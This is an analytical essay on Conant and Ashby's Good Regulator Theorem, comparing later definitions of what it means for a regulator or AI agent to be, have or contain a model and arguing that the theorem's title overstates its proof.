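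Philosophers still disagree about how much this damages Russell's view. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replied that Newman had not shown that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguished two readings of Russell. If Russell meant only that suitable relations exist, our knowledge of the world amounts to a count of its objects. If he meant that we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between them, our knowledge is far from trivial. Newman had allowed for this, since he thought a statement about structure could be important if it concerned "a given, definite, relation".

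Newman also thought it meaningless to speak of the structure of a collection with no relations among its members. By that standard, calling a regulator "isomorphic" with the bare set of states in Conant and Ashby's proof can only be a claim about the number of states and actions.

Some philosophers of science doubt that shared structure makes one thing a representation of another, even when the relations are definite. In an argument that Downes summarises, Mauricio Suárez rejects both similarity and isomorphism as accounts of representation, and gives a role to the perspective of the person doing the representing. One difficulty is that if a map is isomorphic to a city, the city is also isomorphic to the map, but nobody would call the city a representation of the map. If a model needs a user, however, most regulators are not models, because nobody consults them as representations, just as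 nobody consults the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature.

### What the regulator would do

A defender of Conant and Ashby can answer Newman without appealing to a user, because the regulator's mapping is a definite relation of the kind Newman asked for. The mapping consists of what the regulator would do in each state, so no interpreter chooses it to make it fit. Anyone can check it by setting the dial to 3 and watching what the regulator does. By contrast, pairing the dial's four positions with the temperatures of a stone on four mornings gives no reason to expect anything of the stone the next time the dial is at 3.

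The mapping also gives the states some structure by grouping together those in which the regulator would take the same action. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, and the regulator's behaviour determines which grouping applies. That grouping is a real fact about the device, and many other devices would group the states differently.

But a real mapping can still capture very little about the system. The constant regulator's mapping is as definite as any other, although it puts all the states into a single group. Conant and Ashby's theorem also places no restriction on what the regulator would do in states that never occur, and engineers often build models for such cases. A model of a harbour in a wave tank is useful because it shows what would happen in a storm that the harbour has never had.

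### Being a model and having one

Virgo and colleagues use Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris's 2018 distinction between being a model and having one. A thing is a model if it behaves like a simplified version of something else, as the lamp does when it goes on and off in step with the counter. A thing has a model if its internal states encode beliefs about something else. A harbour pilot, for example, has a model of the harbour. The pilot can be wrong about where a sandbank lies, and can use the same knowledge to bring a ship in or to keep one out.

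Conant and Ashby's title claims that a good regulator must be a model. Having a model is not mathematically more demanding than being one, although it sounds so. Virgo and colleagues interpret their earlier work with Manuel Baltieri as showing that being a model implies having one, in senses close to theirs. They also admit that their theory blurs the distinction, because the beliefs it ascribes to a regulator belong as much to the observer who ascribes them.

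### Three test cases

People have proposed several stricter definitions of a model. One way to compare them is by whether they exclude the constant regulator, the identity regulator and a lookup table, which is a regulator that only finds its input in a stored list and takes the action listed for it. A good definition need not exclude all three, since a lookup table, for example, may contain a great deal of knowledge. But a definition that admits all three is open to the same objection as the 1970 definition.

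Machine learning has a similar problem. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and even a policy can count as containing one. The control tower that follows a list behaves exactly like the one that works out which runway is closed, so a definition based only on behaviour can't exclude lookup tables. Excluding them requires a condition on the regulator's internal workings or its size.

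### A memory for many tasks

The strictest proposal in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* concerns what a regulator stores. The regulator first makes an observation and keeps some memory of it. It then receives a task and chooses an action using only the memory and the task. Wentworth assumes that the regulator performs every task as well as possible on average, and that it stores as little information as that requires. The tasks must also be varied enough that any two observations with different implications for the system's state call for different actions in at least one task.

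Under these conditions, two observations produce the same memory exactly when they imply the same posterior, meaning the same probabilities for the system's states. Observations with the same posterior have the same best actions, so storing the difference between them would waste memory. If the posteriors differ, some task requires different actions, so the memory has to distinguish the observations.

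Suppose an air traffic controller receives a report in the morning about whether the north runway will be closed, and has to act on it in the afternoon. If the controller only has to guess whether the runway is closed, they need to remember which answer is more likely, but not whether the chance of closure was 70% or 80%. But if they may also have to decide whether to pay for a precaution that is worthwhile only when that chance is above 75%, they have to remember the difference. If the threshold could be any probability, they have to remember the probability itself.

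Wentworth's conditions exclude a regulator with a constant memory whenever two observations imply different posteriors. They exclude an identity regulator, whose memory is a copy of the observation, only if the observation includes irrelevant detail. If every observation implies a different posterior, the copy is as small as it can be. A lookup table can qualify, because the theorem determines which observations the memory distinguishes but not how the regulator works out what to store.

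Wentworth notes that the choice of encoding remains open. Label 17 might stand for 70% and label 3 for 71%, so the memory need not reflect how close the two probabilities are. Newman's complaint therefore still partly applies, since the match between labels and posteriors preserves only which posteriors differ. But the match isn't arbitrary, because what the regulator would store after each observation determines it.

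### Reproducing the disturbance

The internal model principle requires a regulator to reproduce the behaviour of the disturbance. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states roughly that if a system eventually cancels every disturbance in some class, it must contain a part that can generate all the disturbances in that class. Sontag describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions.

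Suppose that a room loses heat at a constant but unknown rate d, and a heater supplies heat at a rate u. The shortfall, or error, is e = d − u. At each step, the controller adds half the current error to the heater's output:

u(t + 1) = u(t) + ½ e(t)

If d is 4 and the heater starts at 0, its output rises to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, approaching 4. When the error reaches zero, the rule becomes u(t + 1) = u(t), the same rule that a constant heat loss follows. The controller then keeps supplying 4 units at zero error. Engineers call this integral control. For a disturbance that varies as a sine wave, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same frequency.

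A controller without memory can't hold the error at zero for different rates of heat loss, because it always gives the same output when the error is zero, and that output would have to be 4 for one rate and 5 for another. This excludes the constant regulator, an identity regulator that copies the error, and any lookup table that lists only an output for each error. The identity regulator sets u = e, so it settles at e = d/2 and leaves half the heat loss uncorrected. A table that also lists the controller's next internal state can hold the error at zero, so the principle excludes only tables without memory.

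An identity regulator that senses the heat loss directly and supplies the same amount of heat can reduce the error to zero. But if the heater delivers 10% less than expected, a tenth of the heat loss is not replaced. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, who proved the best-known version of the internal model principle in the 1970s, required the controller to succeed even when the equipment it controls changes. Sontag explains that the principle needs some condition like this because a system whose output is zero whatever the disturbance needs no internal model. His own theorem replaces this robustness condition with one that requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the disturbance.

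Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examined a more abstract version in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. In the simplest case, where neither system has inputs, their definition of a model requires the kind of mapping that took the counter to the lamp, one that respects how both systems change over time and reaches every state of the model. A controller with only one state meets this condition whatever the rest of the system does. It is also trivial by their definition, which applies when the model and the rest of the system evolve independently, so that knowing the model's state reveals nothing about the rest.

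They also question two assumptions behind the abstract theorem. The first is that the controller stops responding to its input once it reaches the target, which it can't do if it has to keep a noisy system within a margin of error. The second, which they find hard to motivate, is that each state of the environment eventually corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Without the second assumption, the theorem makes the controller a model of the whole system, including itself, not just the environment.

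The classical theorems give the most concrete notion of a model among these proposals, but they require an exact internal copy, a demand that *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls unrealistic in practice. The copy is also limited to whatever generates the disturbance, so the controller in the example reproduces the constant heat loss but contains no description of the room.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

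Virgo and colleagues count a regulator as good if it can keep itself and its environment within an acceptable set of joint states. Suppose a thermostat's heater warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 22 °C and on again at 19 °C. The temperature is therefore 19, 20 or 21 °C while the heater is on, and 20, 21 or 22 °C while it is off.

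An observer can now ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19, 20 or 21 °C, and when the heater is off, that it is 20, 21 or 22 °C. For these beliefs to change consistently, the new belief after each action and sensor reading must include every state of the environment that is still possible. It may be less precise than the evidence allows, as when the thermostat reads exactly 20 °C and the observer still ascribes the whole range.

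The main theorem of Virgo and colleagues states that an agent is a good regulator if and only if an observer can ascribe beliefs to it that update in this way and always imply that its goal is satisfied. Unlike the 1970 definition, this separates good regulators from bad ones. A thermostat that always lets the room reach 30 °C can't have such beliefs if its goal is to stay below 25 °C.

Each of the three test cases qualifies if it regulates successfully. The extreme example is a doorstop, which has only one state, so it has a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial and advise against taking it seriously. They say the beliefs and goals are the two sets of joint states "in disguise", so the theorem mostly translates successful regulation into the language of belief. It assumes little about the regulator, although it covers only deterministic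 systems that change in discrete steps. But the observer has to decide what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which set of joint states to use.

### Shared algorithmic information

Ruffini defines a model by how much the programs for the regulator and its world have in common. If K(W) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the world and K(R) is the same for the regulator, the information they share is

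M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

where K(W,R) is the length of the shortest program for both together. The regulator contains a model of the world if this quantity is positive, apart from a small allowance for technical details.

This definition works well on the test cases. The constant and identity regulators have very short programs, so they can share at most a few bits of information with the world. A lookup table counts as a model if its entries suit a complicated world, but not if they are random.

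Whether a good regulator must contain a model in this sense is less clear. Ruffini measures success by how much the regulator shortens the description of the world's output. The improvement, Δ, is the complexity of the output with the regulator switched off minus its complexity with the regulator on. For any particular world and regulator that produce the observed output x, Ruffini proves that

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

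where C is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ halves this upper limit on the pair's probability.

A very short regulator that blocks all variation is a test case for the result. Suppose the unregulated flow of water through a pipe takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a 20-bit regulator keeps a valve shut. The flow is then always zero, which takes perhaps 10 bits to describe, so Δ is about 990. But the regulator can share at most about 20 bits with the world, because its whole program is only 20 bits long.

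The inequality makes this pair of world and regulator very improbable but not impossible, so the valve doesn't contradict it. The pair is improbable mainly because the world is complicated. Ruffini's proof includes a factor of 2^(−K(R)), which penalises long regulators, and then drops it to simplify the result. A 1,020-bit regulator that includes a complete copy of the 1,000-bit world shares 1,000 more bits of information with the world than the valve does, but its program is also 1,000 bits longer, so with the factor restored the inequality favours neither regulator.

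Ruffini also concludes that shared information well below Δ is exponentially unlikely overall. A limit on each pair's probability doesn't imply this, because the same valve would block the flow in any of an enormous number of complicated worlds, and their small probabilities can add up. Ruffini concedes that a simple output doesn't prove that the regulator shares much information with the world, but argues that a complex output with the regulator off can supply the missing evidence. The valve meets that condition too, so it is a counterexample to the stronger conclusion. K is also difficult to measure in practice, because no program can compute it in general and compression software gives only upper estimates.

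### Reading a model from the inside

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a model by what one can read from a network's internal activity. For example, a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner contains a world model if a simple function of its internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because otherwise one could apply any function and call the result a model, which is close to Newman's objection. Researchers often allow only linear functions, which are essentially weighted sums.

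Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. A model is "learned" if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result, and "emergent" if no equally simple function of the output does. It is "causal" if it helps determine some aspect of the output that varies. Their example of a causal model is a single neuron in a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The neuron's activity tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When researchers held it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text.

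A constant regulator has no causal model because its output never varies. An identity regulator copies its input, so anything one can read from the copy is just as easy to read from the input, and the regulator therefore has no learned model.

Li and colleagues also think it unhelpful to say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it only looks up each sequence of moves in a table. But their main conditions don't always exclude such a table. Suppose that two switches control a staircase light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. No weighted sum of the switch positions gives the state of the light. If a table has one internal unit for each of the four combinations, though, adding the units for the two combinations that turn the light on gives its state. By these conditions, the table seems to have learned a model of the light.

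Li and colleagues suggest an extra check that solves this problem. We replace the network's first stage with a random function and see whether an equally simple reading is still possible. If we assign the four combinations to the four units at random, the sum of two units still gives the state of the light, so the table does no better than a random one.

This proposal can exclude all three test cases, but it requires access to the network's internal activity and a decision about which functions count as simple. It concerns only the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work. It also includes no theorem about good regulators, and Li and colleagues explicitly don't assume that a system that performs perfectly must have a world model.

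### Recovering the world from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do address the effects of actions. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′|s, a), which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. They ask whether someone could work out these probabilities from the agent's policy alone.

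The method offers the agent choices between two goals. Suppose the agent has to take action a in state s a hundred times. It can aim for the environment to move to s′ at most k times, or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. If the true probability of moving to s′ is 0.3, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" when k is 29 or less, and "at most k" when k is 30 or more. An observer can vary k, see where the agent's choice changes, and estimate the probability at 0.3.

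The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Let n be the largest number of successive subgoals in the goals that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is the true transition probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, the limit is about 0.065 for an optimal agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often. For n = 10,001, both limits are ten times smaller.

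A constant regulator makes the same first move for every k. So does an identity regulator that always starts in the same state, because it ignores the goal. Both therefore fail some of the tasks completely and don't meet the theorem's conditions. A lookup table can meet them if it lists a suitable action for every goal and history. In the example, the table contains the transition probability only as the point where its entries for the first move change, at k = 30. Richens and colleagues make clear that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

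The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals.

The theorem assumes a deterministic agent that can see the whole state of a finite, unchanging environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to partly hidden environments and to agents that act partly by chance, provided the agent's failure rate is below one half. So an agent can't avoid containing a world model just by behaving randomly, whereas a little randomness was enough to do so under the 1970 definition.

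Richens and colleagues' argument requires an agent that is competent at many goals that take several steps. They proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy does not usefully narrow the possible values of any transition probability. Conant and Ashby's regulator acts once and has a single standard of success, so this kind of argument gives no reason to expect a world model in it.

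### How the proposals compare

Only Li and colleagues' proposal can exclude lookup tables that have a memory, and it is also the only one without a theorem linking models to good performance. The table shows which test cases can count as a model, or as having one, under each proposal.

| Proposal | Constant regulator | Identity regulator | Lookup table | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: minimal memory | no | only if its input has no irrelevant detail | yes | optimal choices, costly storage and a rich set of later tasks |
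| Internal model principle | no in the classical theorems; a trivial model in the abstract version | no | only with a memory | exact regulation, plus robustness or a similar condition |
| Virgo and colleagues: ascribed beliefs | yes, but it may be trivial | yes, if it regulates | yes, if it regulates | an observer who chooses the agent, the goal and the set of joint states |
| Ruffini: shared algorithmic information | no, beyond a few bits | no, beyond a few bits | yes, if its entries suit the world | a measure that no program can compute, and no proof that good regulators must meet the definition |
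| Li and colleagues: simple decoding | no | no | no, with the random check | access to the network's internal activity and a choice of simple functions |
| Richens and colleagues: recoverable transitions | no | no | yes | competence at many goals with several steps, in a finite and unchanging environment |

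## How far the title goes beyond the proof

The stricter theorems reach their conclusions by assuming more, such as robustness or competence at many goals. Conant and Ashby assumed neither, but gave their paper a title as strong as any later claim. They knew that the title was stronger than the theorem. They write in the introduction that "some qualifications are essential" to the title, and say in the abstract that they will give the exact assumptions. The qualifications in the rest of the paper leave a much smaller claim.

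### "Every good regulator"

The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby concede part of this in their first comment after the proof: "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands", the systems they regulate. They add that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex, but Virgo and colleagues conclude that the theorem is still weaker than the title's claim, even on the paper's own terms.

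Conant and Ashby don't mention the other gap, between "good" in the title and "optimal" in the proof. Suppose a regulator returns the four-position dial to 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and turns it one position too far in the other. The outcome entropy is only 0.08 bits, and most people would call the regulator good. But it isn't optimal, and its action isn't a function of the state, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, however rare its mistakes are.

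A weaker claim does hold for this regulator. No two turns of the dial tie, so for someone who knows the starting position, the turn and the final position reveal each other. The two are therefore equally uncertain:

H(R|S) = H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z)

The inequality holds because knowing the starting position can't increase the average uncertainty about the final one. If the outcome entropy is 0.08 bits, the turn can have at most 0.08 bits of randomness once the state is known, so it is very nearly a function of the state. Conant and Ashby could have claimed this much for good regulators in general, except when actions tie, because a regulator can choose among tied actions at random without affecting the outcome.

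"Good" also means only that the outcome is consistent, whether or not anyone wants it. Ruffini lists this as a limitation of the theorem, because low entropy "can reward trivial predictable outcomes". This gap matters less than the others, because the original paper first mentions a more natural standard, that the outcome must belong to a set of good outcomes, and a mapping is enough under that standard too. If a regulator always keeps the outcome within that set, a designer can keep one of its actions for each state and discard the rest, and the outcome will still always be good. Only the lemma no longer holds, because a regulator may now choose at random between two different good outcomes.

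### "Isomorphic with the system"

The abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic with the system being regulated". The theorem establishes only a mapping, and a comment after the proof uses the phrase "homo- or isomorphism". The mapping may send every state to the same action, and it has to be one-to-one only under conditions on the outcome table that the theorem doesn't include.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study of language models that check the output of other language models, has a better description. It describes Conant and Ashby's model as a partition that separates any two situations calling for different responses. A partition sorts the states into groups, here by the action the regulator takes. The theorem still allows partitions that are finer than necessary, because "simplest" doesn't rule out needless variation between states.

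### "A model of that system"

People usually want a model of a system to show how the system behaves over time. Conant and Ashby's informal restatement of the theorem encourages readers to expect such a model by describing the regulator's actions as "the system's actions as seen through a mapping". In the proof, though, S is a set of events with fixed frequencies, and their order doesn't matter.

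Two versions of the dial show the difference. In one, the system picks each starting position at random. In the other, the starting positions cycle through 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, regardless of where the regulator last left the dial. Each position occurs a quarter of the time in both versions, and the outcome table is the same, so the same four mappings are optimal. A regulator built for either version would work equally well on the other, and nobody could tell from its mapping which one it was built for, even though the second version is completely predictable and the first is not predictable at all.

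Conant and Ashby allow the variables to depend on earlier events, which lets the theorem cover regulators with memory. For example, one could define the state of the dial as its last two starting positions. But the proof would treat each pair only as a label with a frequency. It wouldn't use information about which pairs can follow which, so the regulator's mapping wouldn't have to reflect that information.

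Under the definition, a regulator can also be a model of something other than "that system". At the airport where snow or a breakdown closes one of two runways, the disturbance determines which runway is closed, which determines the optimal control tower's instruction. The instruction is therefore a function of the disturbance too, so the tower is as much a model of the snow and breakdowns as of the runways.

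### "Making a model is thus necessary"

This sentence from the abstract uses "model" in a different sense from the proof. Conant and Ashby hoped that designers who start by modelling an airport's traffic would no longer have the "nagging fear" that others would judge their work useless. Such a model describes the traffic and helps the designer find a good regulator. The model in the theorem is the regulator itself, considered as a function from states to actions, so designers who had to make that model first would have to start by building the finished regulator.

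So the theorem doesn't give a doubtful sponsor a reason to pay for a traffic simulation. An engineer could build an optimal regulator for the dial without simulating it first. They would try the four turns from each of the four starting positions, 16 trials at most, and keep the turn that ends at 0 for each position.

Conant and Ashby would reply that the engineer has made a model anyway, because they explicitly allow for models that develop as a regulator improves. By their definition, they would be right. But the proof compares finished policies without considering how they were reached, so it gives no reason to prefer one way of starting over another. Virgo and colleagues decline to draw the same design advice from their own theorem, by which even a doorstop can count as having a model. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and they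 would expect the beliefs an observer ascribes to the detective to reflect real knowledge.

### The claim about the brain

Conant and Ashby apply the theorem to the brain twice. In the abstract they qualify the claim, writing that the brain must learn by forming a model of its environment so far as it is to be a successful and efficient regulator for survival. At the end of the paper they write that there can no longer be any question whether the brain models its environment, because it "must". They mention the qualifications in the sentence before, but only in brackets.

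Conant and Ashby had a sensible reason for wanting such a result. They wanted a standard for judging the brain, similar to the one engineers can apply to the heart. People had long assumed that whatever the brain does is right, since it is the organ of thinking, and they had once thought the same of the heart. But engineers who understand pumps know what a heart should do and can measure how well it does it.

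The theorem does provide a small part of one. If an animal's behaviour varies by chance while the state of its surroundings stays the same, the variation either makes the outcome less consistent or makes no difference to it. But this doesn't establish that the brain is a model. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) recounts the neurophysiologist John Eccles's observation that nerve cells release their chemical signals partly by chance. If some of this randomness reaches an animal's behaviour, the theorem doesn't apply to the animal's brain, because the brain isn't optimal if the randomness affects the outcome and isn't "simplest" if it doesn't.

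Survival would also have to amount to low entropy, but an animal that always dies has a perfectly predictable fate, which has low entropy too. Brains that are good enough to keep an animal alive would have to be optimal. "Model" would have to mean more than that behaviour depends on the surroundings, because anyone who studies animals already knows that it does. Finally, the abstract makes a claim about learning, which isn't part of the proof.

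The conclusion may still be true, but the evidence for it comes from experiments. As Li and colleagues recount, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported in 1971, the year after the theorem, that some neurons in a rat's brain become active when the animal is in a particular place. These neurons are now called place cells. In 2005, Hafting and others described grid cells, which are active at regularly spaced points across the ground. Li and colleagues treat both as parts of an internal map that rats need to find their way. Researchers found these cells by recording from the brain, so the case for the map does not depend on the theorem.

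### From "be" to "contain"

The title says that a good regulator must *be* a model, but many recent writers say that it must *contain* one. Conant and Ashby's notation shows why this is a different claim. They use one typeface for the regulator as an object and another for R, the set of events in it. The theorem relates the events in R to those in S, whereas a model that the regulator contains would be part of the object.

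A regulator can satisfy the theorem without having any such part. Suppose someone fixes a lead weight to the rim of the dial, so that the dial always swings round and comes to rest at 0. (If the weight starts exactly at the top, it needs a slight knock.) The weight produces the right turn from every position, and the turn is a one-to-one function of the starting position. By the 1970 definition, the weight is an optimal regulator and a model of the dial.

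Some restatements also strengthen the word "model". In June 2025, Alicea and colleagues attributed to Conant and Ashby the view that a good regulator "must contain a good approximation of that system". An approximation resembles what it approximates, but the mapping in the proof doesn't require an action to resemble the state it responds to. In June 2026, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cited the theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. According to that paper, the model has to capture every feature necessary for control, which may include "spatial, temporal, and social structures and dynamics", none of which appear in the theorem.

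*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (February 2026) is more cautious. It says an organism must "have, or embody" a model, which can be elaborate or very simple. Its example of a simple model is that of a roundworm, whose nervous system largely fixes in advance how it switches between movements. The paper notes that this model prescribes the switches more than it describes them. Conant and Ashby's mapping is also prescriptive, since it specifies only what to do in each state.

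The meaning can change within a single paper. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (Zhuravlev, March 2026) applies the theorem to a speculative physics in which space is a changing network and observers are lasting parts of it. Zhuravlev states the 1970 result fairly accurately, then turns to the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, noting that the model there is an outside observer's interpretation. The paper's own proposition is consistent with this, concluding that the network's observers "can be interpreted as" maintaining internal models. But in the next section Zhuravlev takes it as established that they must model their environment, and in the abstract describes the theorem as "requiring them to maintain internal models". Zhuravlev then derives how observers must adjust their models' parameters as they learn. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues doesn't imply that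 there are parameters to adjust, since a doorstop satisfies it and has none. The parameters come from Zhuravlev's definition of a lasting observer, which already includes a model with parameters.

Even Bishop and Nasuto, who argue in a 2026 paper against citing the theorem as support for machine consciousness, accept the new wording. They grant "entirely" that regulation requires internal models, but object that a model isn't enough for consciousness, since a thermostat has one and nobody thinks it conscious. They could also have disputed that regulation requires a model. If the theorem doesn't show that a regulator contains one, the argument they oppose fails whether or not a model is enough for consciousness.

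The regulator in the proof has access to the system's state itself, which makes a model less necessary. This counts against a popular correction of the title, that a good regulator must contain a model or have access to one.

Other recent papers acknowledge the theorem's limits. Li and colleagues grant that it has inspired many people, but say that Conant and Ashby "interpret" it as a result about models. They don't find it immediately useful for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Ruffini reports the criticism that the proof doesn't clearly deliver the headline claim, and calls the theorem's notion of a model weak. Yet the same paper glosses the theorem as "every good regulator is (contains) a model of the system", changing "is" to "contains" only in brackets. Its conclusion makes the stronger inference that a successful regulator probably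 *uses* a model. Ruffini's own theorem concerns only how much information the regulator and the world share.

### A title that fits the proof

One could replace the title with "The simplest optimal regulator of a system is a function of the system's state". This is accurate but nearly empty, because "simplest" already means that the regulator takes one action in each state. The lemma supports a better title, which can even keep the word "every":

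*Every Optimal Regulator of a System Makes the Outcome a Function of the System's State*

"Optimal" means the same here as in the paper, and we ignore states that never occur. The new title doesn't mention models, and it doesn't have to mention simplicity, because it is also true of regulators that choose at random between tied actions.

Some conclusions that people draw from the old title depend on the word "model" and don't follow without it. Good performance alone doesn't show that a device or an animal contains a model, and a designer needn't begin by building one. Zhuravlev's rule for learning doesn't follow either.

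Other claims can rest on different results, usually in a narrower form. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent can achieve many multi-step goals, its policy determines approximate transition probabilities for its environment. This partly supports the claim in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, but not the requirement that the model capture everything necessary for control. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing some accident. Even for an optimal agent that can handle goals with 101 successive subgoals, their formula allows an error of about 1.4 percentage points in that probability. The model recovered from the agent's policy could therefore omit the accident entirely.

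Kumar and colleagues restate the theorem in the "contain" form, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it. They argue that a language model can't detect whether an answer contradicts a document it hasn't been given, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two cases. They then tested three language models as judges on a benchmark of factual claims, using a score for which 0.5 is chance. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Most of the numerical predictions they had drawn from the theory of regulation failed, and they base their advice to designers on the measurements instead.
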